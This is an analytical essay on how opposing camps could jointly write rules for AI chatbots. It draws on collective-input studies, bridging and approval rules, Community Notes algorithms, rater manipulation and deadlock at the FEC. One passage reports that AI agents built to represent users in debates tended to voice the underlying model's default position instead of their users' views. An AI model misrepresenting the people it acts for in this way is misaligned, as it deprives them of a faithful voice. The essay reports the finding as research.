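The public asked for balance, and the model seems to have responded partly by refusing to answer political questions, which is closer to Clause C than to Clause B. Declining to pick an answer in an opinion poll is a reasonable way to be impartial, and it doesn't mean the model would refuse to explain both sides to someone who asked. The model was more willing to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why it wasn't, while the other model declined to take a view.

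#### What followed

The experiment had a small direct effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights, to Claude's constitution. In January 2026 it published a much longer constitution, written mainly by its own staff.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* describes a deliberative process in the United States on what politically unbiased AI should mean. The organisation argues that in a polarised country, no definition written by experts will satisfy all sides.

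### OpenAI's survey

In 2025, OpenAI showed people answers from a chatbot and worked out from their reactions what they wanted the rules in its Model Spec to be. It didn't ask them to read the Model Spec or propose rules for it. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains the procedure.

About 1,000 people living in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. Each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. For each prompt they saw four possible answers, three of which OpenAI had generated to reflect different opinions about the best reply. They ranked the answers, explained their ranking, and rated or wrote criteria for a good answer.

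OpenAI then had a reasoning model rank the same answers by applying the Model Spec. Participants agreed with that ranking about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Participants can agree with the Model Spec 80% of the time on average even if one camp disagrees much more often. For example, if a quarter of them agreed half the time and everyone else agreed 90% of the time, the average would be 80%. OpenAI focused on preferences shared across the crowd. It recognised that participants' disagreements reveal divides that no single default can satisfy, but left them for later research.

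#### From disagreement to proposal

OpenAI tried two ways of turning the gaps into changes to the text. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements and proposed new wording. The ranking model then applied the new wording, and OpenAI kept the proposals that brought the model's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other version, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported those changes.

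The researcher sometimes noticed things that the automated method missed. In one conversation, she could tell that participants would want the chatbot to pick up on an indirect hint of suicidal intent. But OpenAI wants to consult many more people, and a person can't read the responses of a million participants.

Every proposal then went through internal review, where staff weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, planned product changes and practical limits. OpenAI said it was less likely to accept changes to the rules that rank highest in the Model Spec. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the study, describes three outcomes:

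| Proposal | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Make clear that the model may write political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic, politician or party | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused | Risk of political targeting on a large scale |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | OpenAI supported it in principle but wanted more research and safeguards |

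The adopted change implies that the model should be as willing to write a speech against legal abortion as one in favour of it, provided the speech doesn't manipulate a particular group by exploiting its characteristics. Both camps could probably accept this, although nobody asked either camp as a group.

OpenAI's refusal to accept tailored content was reasonable too. Someone ranking four answers to a single prompt has no reason to think about what would happen if a campaign sent each of a million voters a different message. But the refusal also shows how little control the participants had, since OpenAI could reject something many of them favoured. OpenAI never asked participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, which it lists among the study's limitations.

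#### Keeping the criteria that fit together

OpenAI reused the survey in January 2026 to study why people prefer one answer to another. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published about 15,000 of the criteria that participants had rated or written, covering 986 prompts. The full collection keeps criteria that conflict. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion is to avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, and another is to include relevant Islamic context.

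A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria for each prompt. It includes neither of the two criteria about religion. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

In a follow-up with 982 people, the short version's scores ranked a pair of answers in the same order as the crowd about 76% of the time. They predicted an individual's preference only a little over 60% of the time. Any summary of a group will describe the average better than each member, so the gap isn't a flaw in the method. But the scores may well be worst at predicting the views of people who hold an unpopular position, whom a veto is meant to protect.

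### AI mediators

A language model can read hundreds of opinions and produce a new draft within minutes, so it could in principle mediate between far more people than a human could. Google DeepMind built a system for this called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought the better argument should prevail in public debate.

Each member of a small group writes an opinion. An AI system drafts several statements that might express the group's common ground, predicts how each member would rank them, and puts forward the one with the best combined ranking. The members criticise this statement, and the system revises it. The process resembles the single-draft method that American mediators used at Camp David, except that the group members don't meet.

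In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Tessler and colleagues reported that British participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. The lead is modest, but even matching human mediators is useful when the system costs so much less. Participants' views also moved closer together. Successful statements took account of dissenting views but kept to the majority's position. An opponent of abortion in a mostly pro-choice group could therefore expect the statement to acknowledge her view but favour the other side.

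### Agents that speak for people

The Habermas Machine still needs people to write and read. Some researchers have built AI agents that deliberate on a person's behalf while she does something else.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public website where AI agents draft group statements on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user and keeps notes on her views. It can then join debates by itself, write an opinion in her name, propose a group statement and rank the statements other agents propose. The site combines the rankings to pick a winning statement. Users can correct anything their agent has written, and a weekly email shows them the agent's action most likely to have misrepresented them.

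The main problem in 140 debates among 159 agents was that the agents sounded alike. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each debate were, with 1 meaning identical. Opinions that agents wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, and those based on a fresh interview about the topic averaged 0.649. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same words. Longer notes on a user didn't make their agent's opinions more distinctive.

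Only 33 opinions came from fresh interviews, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, Low and colleagues suspect that the agents were expressing the underlying language model's default position instead of the user's view. This would be a serious fault in an abortion debate, because if both camps' agents drifted towards that position, they would agree easily without representing their users.

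*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger study by researchers at Google DeepMind. AI agents interviewed people and then discussed AI policy with one another, each sending one message per round. A separate AI writer revised a single draft after each round.

The study began with 1,000 simulated debates about how to govern large groups of AI agents, with a language model playing each persona. The debates produced some interesting ideas, such as whistleblower protections for agents that report other agents' bad behaviour. But every debate ended at the earliest possible round because all the personas had already agreed. They were too easily satisfied with whatever text the writer produced.

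The researchers therefore switched to a task in which the agents had to divide an entire budget among four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. More money for one priority meant less for another, and real disagreements appeared.

The same method could help people drafting a behaviour policy. Two camps may readily agree that an answer on abortion should be "balanced". If they have to divide 300 words among the case for legal abortion, the case against it, the current law and the medical facts, they will quickly find out whether they mean the same thing by "balanced".

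#### Which agents got their way

In 5,947 simulated budget debates, the researchers varied the agents' instructions and measured how close the final budget came to what each persona wanted. An agent had more influence if it was told to write longer messages or to be less cooperative. It also did better if it spoke later or stated its preferences as numbers. Exaggerating those numbers helped less than stating them honestly. Whether an agent relied on logic or on personal stories made no significant difference.

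Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those running on the other four models, and agents running on Mistral Large had less.

These results came from simulations and may not carry over to agents that represent real people. If they do, an organised camp could gain influence without persuading anyone. A national advocacy group, for example, could email its members instructions for making their agents long-winded and stubborn. The researchers suggest limiting how often an agent may speak, but they haven't tested this.

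#### What 746 people thought of it

 In the last experiment the people were real, but they did not talk to one another. When they spoke for themselves, it was in a discussion with four AI agents that played other members of the public. The 746 participants, whom the researchers recruited to match the US population on traits including political affiliation, tried three procedures in random order and rated each out of 10:

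| Procedure | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Speaking for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| Having an agent speak for them | 6.9 |
| Giving their views to a single AI model, which then wrote the policy | 6.1 |

People liked speaking for themselves best, but they rated the first two procedures about equally fair. Anthis and colleagues calculate that agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single model and speaking in person. That figure comes from a separate questionnaire; based on the ratings in the table, agents closed just over half the gap. Participants split evenly when asked to compare agents with a discussion among humans, which none of them had tried in the study.

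Most participants felt that their agent had represented them accurately, but one complained that it "was steamrolled". Those with less cooperative agents were keener on having one, though if everyone chose a stubborn agent, the debates would presumably be harder to finish. About 80% of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system.

### Did opposing camps have to agree?

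Only Collective Constitutional AI came close to requiring it, and the groups whose agreement it required were not political camps.

| Procedure | Who wrote the text | Did opposing camps have to agree? | Who decided what to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's forums on AI | The organisers wrote the questions | No, each person answered separately | The companies |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Participants, with editing by researchers | Partly: two groups with different voting records both had to approve | Anthropic |
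| OpenAI's survey | OpenAI's researchers and models | No, OpenAI pooled the answers | OpenAI |
| Habermas Machine | An AI model | No, it combined the rankings | Nobody, as it was an experiment |
| Google DeepMind's agents | An AI model | No, the AI writer settled the final budget | Nobody, as it was an experiment |

Citizens in these projects never had the power both to write rules and to block them. A developer could give them both powers by combining the methods. It would randomly recruit equal numbers of supporters and opponents of legal abortion, let them propose and revise clauses during a deliberative weekend, and count the final private ballot separately for each camp.

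The discussions might not go as well if participants could veto clauses at the end. Fishkin avoids group decisions to protect people from pressure, and drafters who know they can block a clause may bargain instead of listening. But he and his colleagues also argue that people reason more carefully when they expect their views to matter. A developer could test this by giving half the groups a binding vote and the other half an advisory one, then comparing how far the two camps moved in each.

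## Deciding what counts as agreement

The approval rule determines whether the votes on a clause amount to agreement. The drafters should fix the rule before voting, because after the count each camp will favour whichever rule gives it the result it wants. The choice of rule matters most when one camp is larger, as it would be if the organisers seated the camps in proportion to public opinion.

### Five rules applied to two clauses

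In this invented example, the larger camp has 70% of the voters and the smaller camp has 30%. Clause A, which opens with the larger camp's case, gets the approval of 90% of the larger camp and 20% of the smaller one. Clause B, the equal-length answer, gets 65% and 60%. Voters may approve both. Pooled approval weights each camp by its share of the voters:

- Clause A: 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 20% = 69%
- Clause B: 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 60% = 63.5%

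| Approval rule | Clause A | Clause B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall majority | 69% | 63.5% | Both pass, and A has more votes |
| Two-thirds of all voters | 69% | 63.5% | Only A passes |
| At least half of each camp | 90% and 20% | 65% and 60% | Only B passes |
| Lower of the two camps' approval | 0.20 | 0.60 | B ranks first |
| Product of the two camps' approval | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.65 × 0.6 = 0.39 | B ranks first |

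The two-thirds rule here adopts the clause that the smaller camp dislikes and rejects the one that most of both camps accept, even though supermajorities have a reputation for protecting minorities. The larger camp has 70% of the votes, so it can reach two-thirds by itself. To guarantee the approval of half the smaller camp, the threshold would have to be 85%, which is the larger camp's 70% plus half of the remaining 30%. A threshold that high would also reject a clause that 80% of each camp liked.

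Requiring a minimum level of support in each camp protects the smaller camp more directly. Northern Ireland's Assembly uses two such tests. The first requires a majority of members voting, including a majority of unionists and a majority of nationalists. The second requires 60% of members voting, including at least 40% of each side. Clause B would pass both. A clause backed by 90% of the larger camp and 45% of the smaller one would have 76.5% support overall but pass only the second test. The looser test makes deadlock less likely, but it can allow a clause that most of one camp opposes.

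The drafters also have to decide how to count abstentions. If 24 of a camp's 50 members vote yes, 16 vote no and 10 abstain, the clause has the support of 60% of those voting but only 48% of the camp. Counting only those voting seems better, provided a minimum number from each camp takes part, because counting the whole camp lets people block a clause by staying away.

### The lower approval and the product

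A threshold doesn't show which clause is best if several pass, so a panel with competing drafts also needs a way to rank them. The simplest bridging score is the lower of the two camps' approval rates. Remesh, an online discussion platform, uses it with groups that the organisers define in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians. The only way to raise a clause's score is to win over people in the camp that likes it less. (Maximum equal approval, a measure used to test a model's answers, rests on a similar idea.)

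Polis, the voting website that Anthropic used for its public constitution, calculates a statement's group-aware consensus score by multiplying the groups' approval rates together. The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit behind Polis, explains in *Group Informed Consensus* that a small group can keep a statement's score low by uniting against it, even if every other group is unanimously in favour.

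The lower approval and the product usually favour the same statements, but they can disagree when the camps differ in size. Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026), in *The Structure of Bridging*, give an example with groups of 70 and 30 voters, in which 60 of the 100 approve a statement:

| Who approves | Approval in each group | Lower approval | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 of the 70 and 18 of the 30 | 60% and 60% | 0.60 | 0.36 |
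| 30 of the 70 and 30 of the 30 | 43% and 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |

The product is higher in the bottom row, even though most of the larger group rejects the statement, because it counts the pairs of approvers with one person from each group. The even split gives 42 × 18 = 756 such pairs, and the lopsided one gives 30 × 30 = 900, out of a possible 2,100. On an abortion panel, the product could therefore favour a clause that a small, united camp strongly supports and most of the larger camp opposes.

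Giving the camps equal numbers of seats reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because strong support in one camp can still make up for weak support in the other. A clause backed by 100% of one camp and 50% of the other has a product of 0.50, slightly above the 0.49 of a clause backed by 70% of each. A fixed pass mark would also be much harder to reach with more groups. If every group approves a statement at 80%, its product is 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

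For an abortion panel, I would adopt a clause only if at least half of each camp approved it. To choose between clauses that pass, I would compare each one's approval in the camp that liked it less and take the highest. A drafter can explain that result to her own side in a sentence: "Even in the camp that liked it less, 60% approved." Multiplying the two camps' approval rates is harder to explain, and its advantages matter less when there are only two camps.

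### High approval for a vague clause

Two camps could both approve the clause on "the dignity of every person" while reading it differently, and no approval rule can reveal such a difference.

In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) measure a policy's ambiguity by asking raters whether it permits each of a set of specific cases and whether it prohibits it. Each case gets a disagreement score of 4x(1 − x), where x is the raters' average judgement on a scale from 0 (certainly not allowed) to 1 (certainly allowed). The score is 0 if everyone agrees and 1 if opinion is evenly divided. If 27 of 30 raters are sure that a case is allowed and three are sure that it isn't, the score is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36. The policy's ambiguity is the average score over all the cases.

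A language model can write the cases and simulate the raters, which makes the method cheap. In one test, the simulated scores correlated substantially with real people's scores, though only on the subject of university speech rules.

Dong and colleagues then applied the method to two large public discussions. They expected vaguer statements to win wider support across groups, but found no such relationship. Vagueness seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. This somewhat eases the worry that a bridging score will reward empty phrases. Vague wording may still help secure a signature in a negotiation, because negotiators choose it to satisfy a particular holdout, while people in an online discussion mostly write what they think.

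### Who belongs to which group

Polis groups people by their voting records, without asking which camp they belong to. Because many people vote on only a few statements, it also adjusts each group's approval rate:

adjusted approval = (number who agree + 1) ÷ (number who vote + 2)

If three of four voters in a group agree, the adjusted figure is 4 ÷ 6, or 67%, instead of 75%. With no votes, it is 50%. The adjustment stops a handful of votes from producing an extreme score.

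The Computational Democracy Project acknowledges that the result still depends heavily on where the software draws the line between groups. Blair and colleagues tested this with data from the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 voters had marked every candidate they approved of. François Bayrou, a centrist with broad support, came first under both alternative measures they propose. Polis's method ranked him 11th of 12, and its top-ranked candidate had supporters who were much more alike than Bayrou's.

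They also hid some of the votes to test whether the rankings stayed reliable. Polis's ranking became noticeably less reliable when fewer than half the votes were visible. When they imitated how Polis chooses which statements to show people, and left only a small share of votes visible, its ranking tended to run opposite to the true one. In the typical Polis discussion they looked at, participants had cast only about 15% of the possible votes. In Collective Constitutional AI, the figure was at most about 14% for the 275 statements the organisers kept, so its ranking may also have been unreliable.

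Blair and colleagues do not sort voters into fixed groups. To score Clause B, they would take another statement, such as "the model should write 'unborn child'", and split the voters into those who approve of it and those who don't. They would measure how well Clause B does on both sides of that split, repeat this for every other statement, and average the results. Their rankings held up much better when votes were missing. But every split counts equally, so if most statements were about politeness, a clause could score well by uniting people who disagree about politeness. They suggest giving more weight to substantial statements.

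An abortion panel that recruits by position avoids most of these difficulties, because no software has to guess the camps.

### How Community Notes estimates agreement

X can't sort its raters in advance, because more than a million people have rated notes and nobody has asked for their politics. Contributors write the notes, and other contributors rate each one as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X's software then fits a formula to predict how rater u will rate note n:

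predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

- μ is the general tendency of all raters to call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's leniency. It is positive for someone who likes most notes and negative for someone who is hard to please.
- i_n is the note's helpfulness once the other terms have explained what they can.
- f_u is the rater's viewpoint, as a position on a line with zero in the middle.
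- f_n is the note's position on the same line. Multiplying f_u by f_n gives a positive number when rater and note are on the same side of zero, and a negative number when they are on opposite sides.

Under the basic rule, X displays a note only if its score, i_n, is at least 0.40. A note that scores −0.08 or below counts as not helpful, and one that scores in between needs more ratings.

The same formula could rate clauses. Suppose that μ is 0.3, every rater is averagely lenient (i_u = 0), and raters sit at either +1 or −1. These figures are invented:

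| | i_n | f_n | Rater at +1 | Rater at −1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.3 + 0 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0.1 | Fails |
| Clause B | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.3 + 0 + 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.8 | 0.3 + 0 + 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.7 | Passes |

If 70% of the raters were at +1, Clause A's average rating would be a fairly high 0.66 because more of its supporters were rating it. Its i_n would still be only 0.20, because the formula attributes the larger camp's enthusiasm to shared viewpoint.

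The software estimates all these values from the ratings alone, by minimising the prediction errors plus a penalty on large values. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) explains that the penalty on μ, i_u and i_n is five times the penalty on the viewpoint terms (0.15 against 0.03). The software therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever it can, and counts only what remains towards a note's helpfulness.

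If five raters at +1 all call a note helpful, each rating is 1, which leaves 0.7 to explain after subtracting μ. With the raters' positions fixed, the best fit puts about 0.58 into f_n and only 0.12 into i_n, so the note fails. More helpful ratings from the same side would hardly change this. But if three raters at +1 and three at −1 all call the note helpful, viewpoint can't explain their agreement, so the best fit puts about 0.68 into i_n, well above the threshold.

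The real system has more models and filters. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, report that f_n must also lie between −0.5 and 0.5, so a very one-sided note can't appear however helpful it seems. The system also ignores raters if fewer than two-thirds of their ratings match its verdicts.

### What changed when X dropped majority rule

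Community Notes, then called Birdwatch, introduced this method at the end of February 2022. Until then it had used what it called majority rule, which required at least 84% of a note's ratings to be positive. Neither Clause A nor Clause B would have passed under that rule, but a note rated almost entirely by one camp could have.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. The viewpoints that the formula assigned to contributors became less sharply divided into two camps. To check this without relying on the formula, they mapped who rated whose notes favourably. The share of hostile relationships rose from 32% to 39%, but the hostility followed camp lines less closely, as a measure of how neatly contributors split into two opposing blocs fell from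 0.74 to 0.65.

One possible reason for the harshness is that new contributors had to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that matched the eventual verdict. Spotting an obvious flaw is a quicker way to do that than checking whether a note's sources support it.

Fewer notes received a verdict under the new rule than would have under the old one, but whether the notes improved is less clear. Bertani and colleagues took 80 notes from each period and asked outside evaluators whether each was helpful. They scored a note by subtracting the percentage who answered "not helpful" from the percentage who answered "helpful". The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but with so few notes the difference could easily be due to chance. They also picked the notes without regard to whether X had displayed them, so the comparison can't show whether the new rule was better at choosing which notes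 to display.

The study also cannot prove that the new rule caused the changes in behaviour, because the number of people rating notes roughly doubled over the same period. But the pattern held among contributors who were active both before and after the rule changed, and X had shown them a banner saying that majority rule no longer applied. It is at least plausible that people rate differently when they know that support from their own side isn't enough. If so, drafters should know the approval rule from the start, because it may affect what they write as well as how they vote.

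### Disagreements that a single line misses

Community Notes places everyone on one line, which mostly corresponds to left and right. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) tested whether one line is enough by refitting the formula to 212.9 million ratings, with two positions for each rater and note.

Adding positions always makes a model fit its own data better, so they judged each version by how well it predicted ratings they had held back. These came from a later and smaller release of the data:

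| Lines in the model | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.377 |
| One | 0.309 |
| Two | 0.290 |
| Three | 0.289 |

The second line clearly helped, and the third hardly did. In another test, raters' positions were worked out without any notes about COVID-19 or Ukraine, then used to predict ratings on both subjects. Positions on the second line still improved the predictions, so they reflect more than which topics people rate.

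Andreou and Sirivianos interpret the second line as trust in institutions, such as public health agencies and mainstream news outlets, because notes about vaccines and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. They did not measure trust directly, and the line may partly reflect region or language.

They then looked at notes that barely divided raters politically and had at least 100 ratings. X displayed 71.5% of those that divided raters least on the second line, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most. A two-line version of the formula wouldn't get the latter notes displayed under the present rule, because their i_n is low in both versions. Some of them may simply be less helpful. But the one-line version loses the information that people at one end of the second line liked them.

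An abortion panel could run into the same problem. A clause telling the model to rely on the main American college of obstetricians for medical facts might win over half of each camp and still be unacceptable to people in both camps who distrust medical bodies. The organisers could treat those people as a group with its own threshold, but every protected group adds another veto. Requiring agreement across both divides is stricter than the present rule on X, and accepting agreement across either one is looser. I would keep the veto for the divide the clause is about and use the discussions to learn about other divides.

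### Busy raters and organised ones

On X, people can rate as many Community Notes as they like. Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, examined about 184 million ratings by 1.3 million people and found that a fifth of the raters had cast about 80% of the ratings. The most active tenth were the most partisan, and leaned towards defending Republican posts and criticising Democratic ones. The researchers inferred these leanings from how people rated notes on posts by accounts with a known party, which is a reasonable guide to behaviour but doesn't establish what anyone believes.

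They then ran X's published code without the ten most active raters. Of the 152,565 displayed notes, 4,587 (about 3%) were no longer shown. That is a lot of influence for ten people out of 1.3 million, but it doesn't show that they were distorting the results. Their ratings had helped those notes to appear, and removing anyone so active would leave gaps.

Organised raters could do more damage. Truong and colleagues simulated 10,750 raters and 20,000 notes, so they could decide in advance which notes were really helpful. Some raters deliberately marked down helpful notes from one side. Once these attackers made up about 20% of raters, practically none of the notes they targeted appeared, and notes from the other side were unaffected. When the honest raters were themselves polarised or chose notes according to viewpoint, as few as 5% could be enough. The filter that removes unreliable raters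 failed because it compares each rater with the consensus, which the attackers had already shifted.

The exact percentages depend on how the simulated raters behave, so they are rough guides to the real system. A one-sided attack is easier to notice than indiscriminate marking down, because the share of the targeted side's notes that appear drops sharply, from around 20% to around 1% in the simulation. But an observer would first have to know which side each note belongs to, and the software's estimates of that can be inaccurate.

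Very active raters aren't a problem for a drafting panel if everyone has one vote on each clause. But a camp threshold deliberately gives small groups a veto, even though similar blocking on Community Notes would look like an attack. On a panel of 100 with camps of 70 and 30, for example, 16 members of the smaller camp can stop a clause.

A panel is vulnerable to people who lie about their position to get a seat. Suppose a camp has 50 seats, and 60% of its honest members support a clause. If ten seats go to impostors who vote no, the clause gets 24 votes from the 40 honest members, one short of half the camp. A determined campaign group could recruit ten people without much difficulty. Organisers can make this harder by inviting people at random instead of taking volunteers, and by asking about abortion among a dozen other subjects, so that nobody knows which answer will earn a seat.

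### Agreement that doesn't last

X users continue to rate a note after it appears, and the software keeps recalculating its status. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X had displayed by mid-2024 and found that 13,202 of them (30.2%) later lost the status that kept them visible. Notes on posts about health or politics were more likely to disappear.

Displaying a note seems to set off the change. Ratings rose by 39% as soon as a note appeared. People whose past ratings resembled the author's became more favourable, and those whose past ratings opposed the author's became more hostile. Both shifts were larger for notes that later vanished. When the researchers removed the ratings that opponents gave after display, the helpfulness scores of the vanished notes rose most.

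Chuai and colleagues conclude that notes disappear more because of partisan or strategic rating than because they are bad. Removing hostile ratings would raise almost any note's score, so that test is weak evidence by itself. Their better evidence is that opponents also marked down notes that cited high-quality sources. Still, some notes probably disappear because a larger audience finds real mistakes in them.

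A panel's vote ends on a fixed day, so a clause can't fall below the agreement threshold after that. This helps developers, who could hardly retrain a model every time a clause lost support. But once the clause was public, it would still face objections from members of each camp who had no part in writing it. Most critics of the consciousness experiments likewise had no part in them.

The panel should therefore decide in advance how an agreed clause can be dropped. If repeal requires the votes of half of each camp, a clause can survive long after one camp has turned against it. If a clause expires unless half of each camp votes to renew it, either camp can end it by not voting to renew it. Having clauses expire after about two years seems better, because a camp risks less by agreeing to a clause it can later end. Two years also gives the drafters time to see how the model behaves before they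 vote again.

### What a few dozen drafters can use

Approval thresholds, the lower of the camps' approval rates, and the product of those rates all work for a panel of any size, since they require only a count of votes in each camp. A small panel has an advantage over X because every member can vote on every item. When Truong and colleagues simulated 2,000 raters who each rated all 2,000 notes, the Community Notes software wrongly held back only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With ratings as sparse as X's, it held back roughly 40% or more, even though every rater was honest.

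Working out people's viewpoints from their votes requires many voters. The Computational Democracy Project reports that Polis has handled groups as small as 40, so the software would run. But 40 drafters voting on 20 clauses would produce only 800 votes. Fitting the Community Notes formula to those votes would mean estimating 121 numbers, two for each drafter and two for each clause, plus μ.

The results would look convincing even if they were meaningless. Andreou and Sirivianos showed this by shuffling the ratings at random and refitting their two-line model. The refitted model still had two lines of about equal importance, although neither could predict anything. They could detect the problem because they had millions of ratings to hold back as a test. A panel that looked for a hidden second divide would almost always find one, and would have too few votes to check whether it was real.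 It would do better to ask its members directly, with a short questionnaire before the first meeting.

Even X has too few ratings in some places. Notes in Greek receive a median of 19 ratings, about half the median for all notes, and X displays a smaller share of them. The difference in display rates disappeared when Andreou and Sirivianos adjusted for the number of ratings, so the cause was a shortage of raters rather than bias in the formula. A company that used the formula for clauses in smaller countries would have the same difficulty.

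A small panel also can't show what the rest of each camp thinks. If 18 of a camp's 30 drafters (60%) approve a clause, then even if the organisers drew those drafters at random, approval in the whole camp could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to 75%, so the vote doesn't establish that most of the camp would approve. A survey of 1,000 people from each camp would narrow the range to about three percentage points either way. The developer could require a clause to win approval from half of each camp on the panel, then from half of each camp in the survey. The drafters would then know from the start that they had to persuade people who hadn't heard their discussions.

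## What happens when the camps cannot agree

No AI developer is known to have given opposing camps a veto over its rules, so evidence on how often they would deadlock has to come from elsewhere. The largest source is Community Notes, where X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Another source is the American public bodies that give two parties equal numbers of seats.

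### How often Community Notes gets stuck

*Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) examines the roughly 1.9 million notes that contributors had submitted by March 2025. Of the notes that called a post misleading, X displayed 11.97%. Raters agreed that another 2.81% were unhelpful, and they never reached a verdict on the other 85.22%.

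Notes about elections did worse than average in all four countries they checked:

| Election | Election notes that X displayed | All notes that X displayed in the same weeks |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| UK general, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| French legislative, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| German federal, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

The figure was 39% for notes about scams, fraud and impersonation. Neither party has a stake in defending scams, so raters from both sides can agree about them.

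Notes can also go unresolved because too few people rate them. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that 88.5% of notes were unresolved and that some never receive the five ratings they need. In *More than 90% of X's Community Notes are never published*, Chopra (2025) described one account that had submitted more than 43,000 notes, mostly about cryptocurrency scams. X published only 3.1% of them, and a shortage of raters is a likelier explanation than disagreement between camps.

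The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* helps to separate disagreement from a lack of ratings as causes of unresolved notes. It covers September 2025 to March 2026, when X was letting AI accounts write notes for people to rate. About 22,500 of the 31,464 AI-written notes were unresolved. Of these, 7,040 lacked ratings, which implies that X's filter for one-sided support stopped the other two-thirds or more. That share may overstate the disagreement, because support can look one-sided when people on the other side never rated the note.

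Agreement is also slow when it comes. *The trust-consensus paradox* (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025), written for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, reports a median gap of 15.6 hours between a post and its note. For false claims about two hurricanes in 2024, the gap was 46 hours, and only 10% of the posts sampled got a visible note. By the time a note appears, most people who will ever see the post have seen it. Drafters can reasonably take longer over a clause that will apply for years, but the model will be answering questions about abortion while they negotiate.

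### The Los Angeles vote count

In June 2026, Community Notes raters deadlocked over posts on X claiming that Spencer Pratt, a conservative running for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late batch. Anyone could check the claim. *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) traced it to a screenshot. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated one group of candidates a minute before the group that included Pratt. Across the two updates, he gained 21,870 votes, more than either of his main rivals. Even the Trump administration's prosecutor in Los Angeles called the claim false.

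DiResta found 60 notes on 29 posts about one rumour. The posts had about 25 million views together. Fifty-one of the notes corrected the claim, and X displayed none of them. Most had plenty of ratings but no consensus. She concludes that party-line disagreement can block a basic fact check. We can't tell from one rumour how often this happens, but the case is a good argument for keeping facts out of the camps' vote. De la Fuente and colleagues reviewed the 25 proposed notes with the most ratings and judged 11 to be accurate and necessary, but X had published only two.

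### Two public bodies with equal party shares

The Federal Election Commission, which enforces American campaign finance law, has six seats. No party can hold more than three, and it takes four votes to open an investigation, make a rule or issue an advisory opinion. Each party can therefore block the other when all the seats are full.

How often the FEC deadlocks depends a good deal on how one counts. In answers to Congress, Cooksey, Dickerson and Trainor, in *Supplemental Responses of Vice Chairman Sean J. Cooksey*, gave figures for enforcement cases from April 2019 to May 2023:

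| | 451 cases that commissioners discussed in a closed meeting | 619 cases, adding those they settled without one |
|---|---|---|
| At least one split vote | 64% | 46.7% |
| A split on every vote except closing the file | 14% | 10.3% |

The three commissioners, all Republicans, argue that the figures overstate the problem because commissioners often propose something they know will fail, to put their view on record, and then agree on the outcome. This is a fair objection to the first row. The second row is a better measure of gridlock, since it covers cases in which the commissioners agreed on nothing of substance.

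Deadlock at the Federal Election Commission (FEC) has become more common even though its four-vote rule has stayed the same. Moore (2025), in *The Positive Power of Three at the FEC*, cites a study by former FEC chair Ann Ravel in which the share of substantive votes ending in partisan deadlock rose from 2.9% in 2006 to 30% in 2016. Moore attributes the rise to three Republican commissioners who arrived in 2008 and voted as a bloc against major enforcement cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Election Commission Nomination* (2022) also describes an increase since 2009, but notes that commissioners still agree in most votes. A drafting panel that works well in its first year could likewise deadlock after a few members change.

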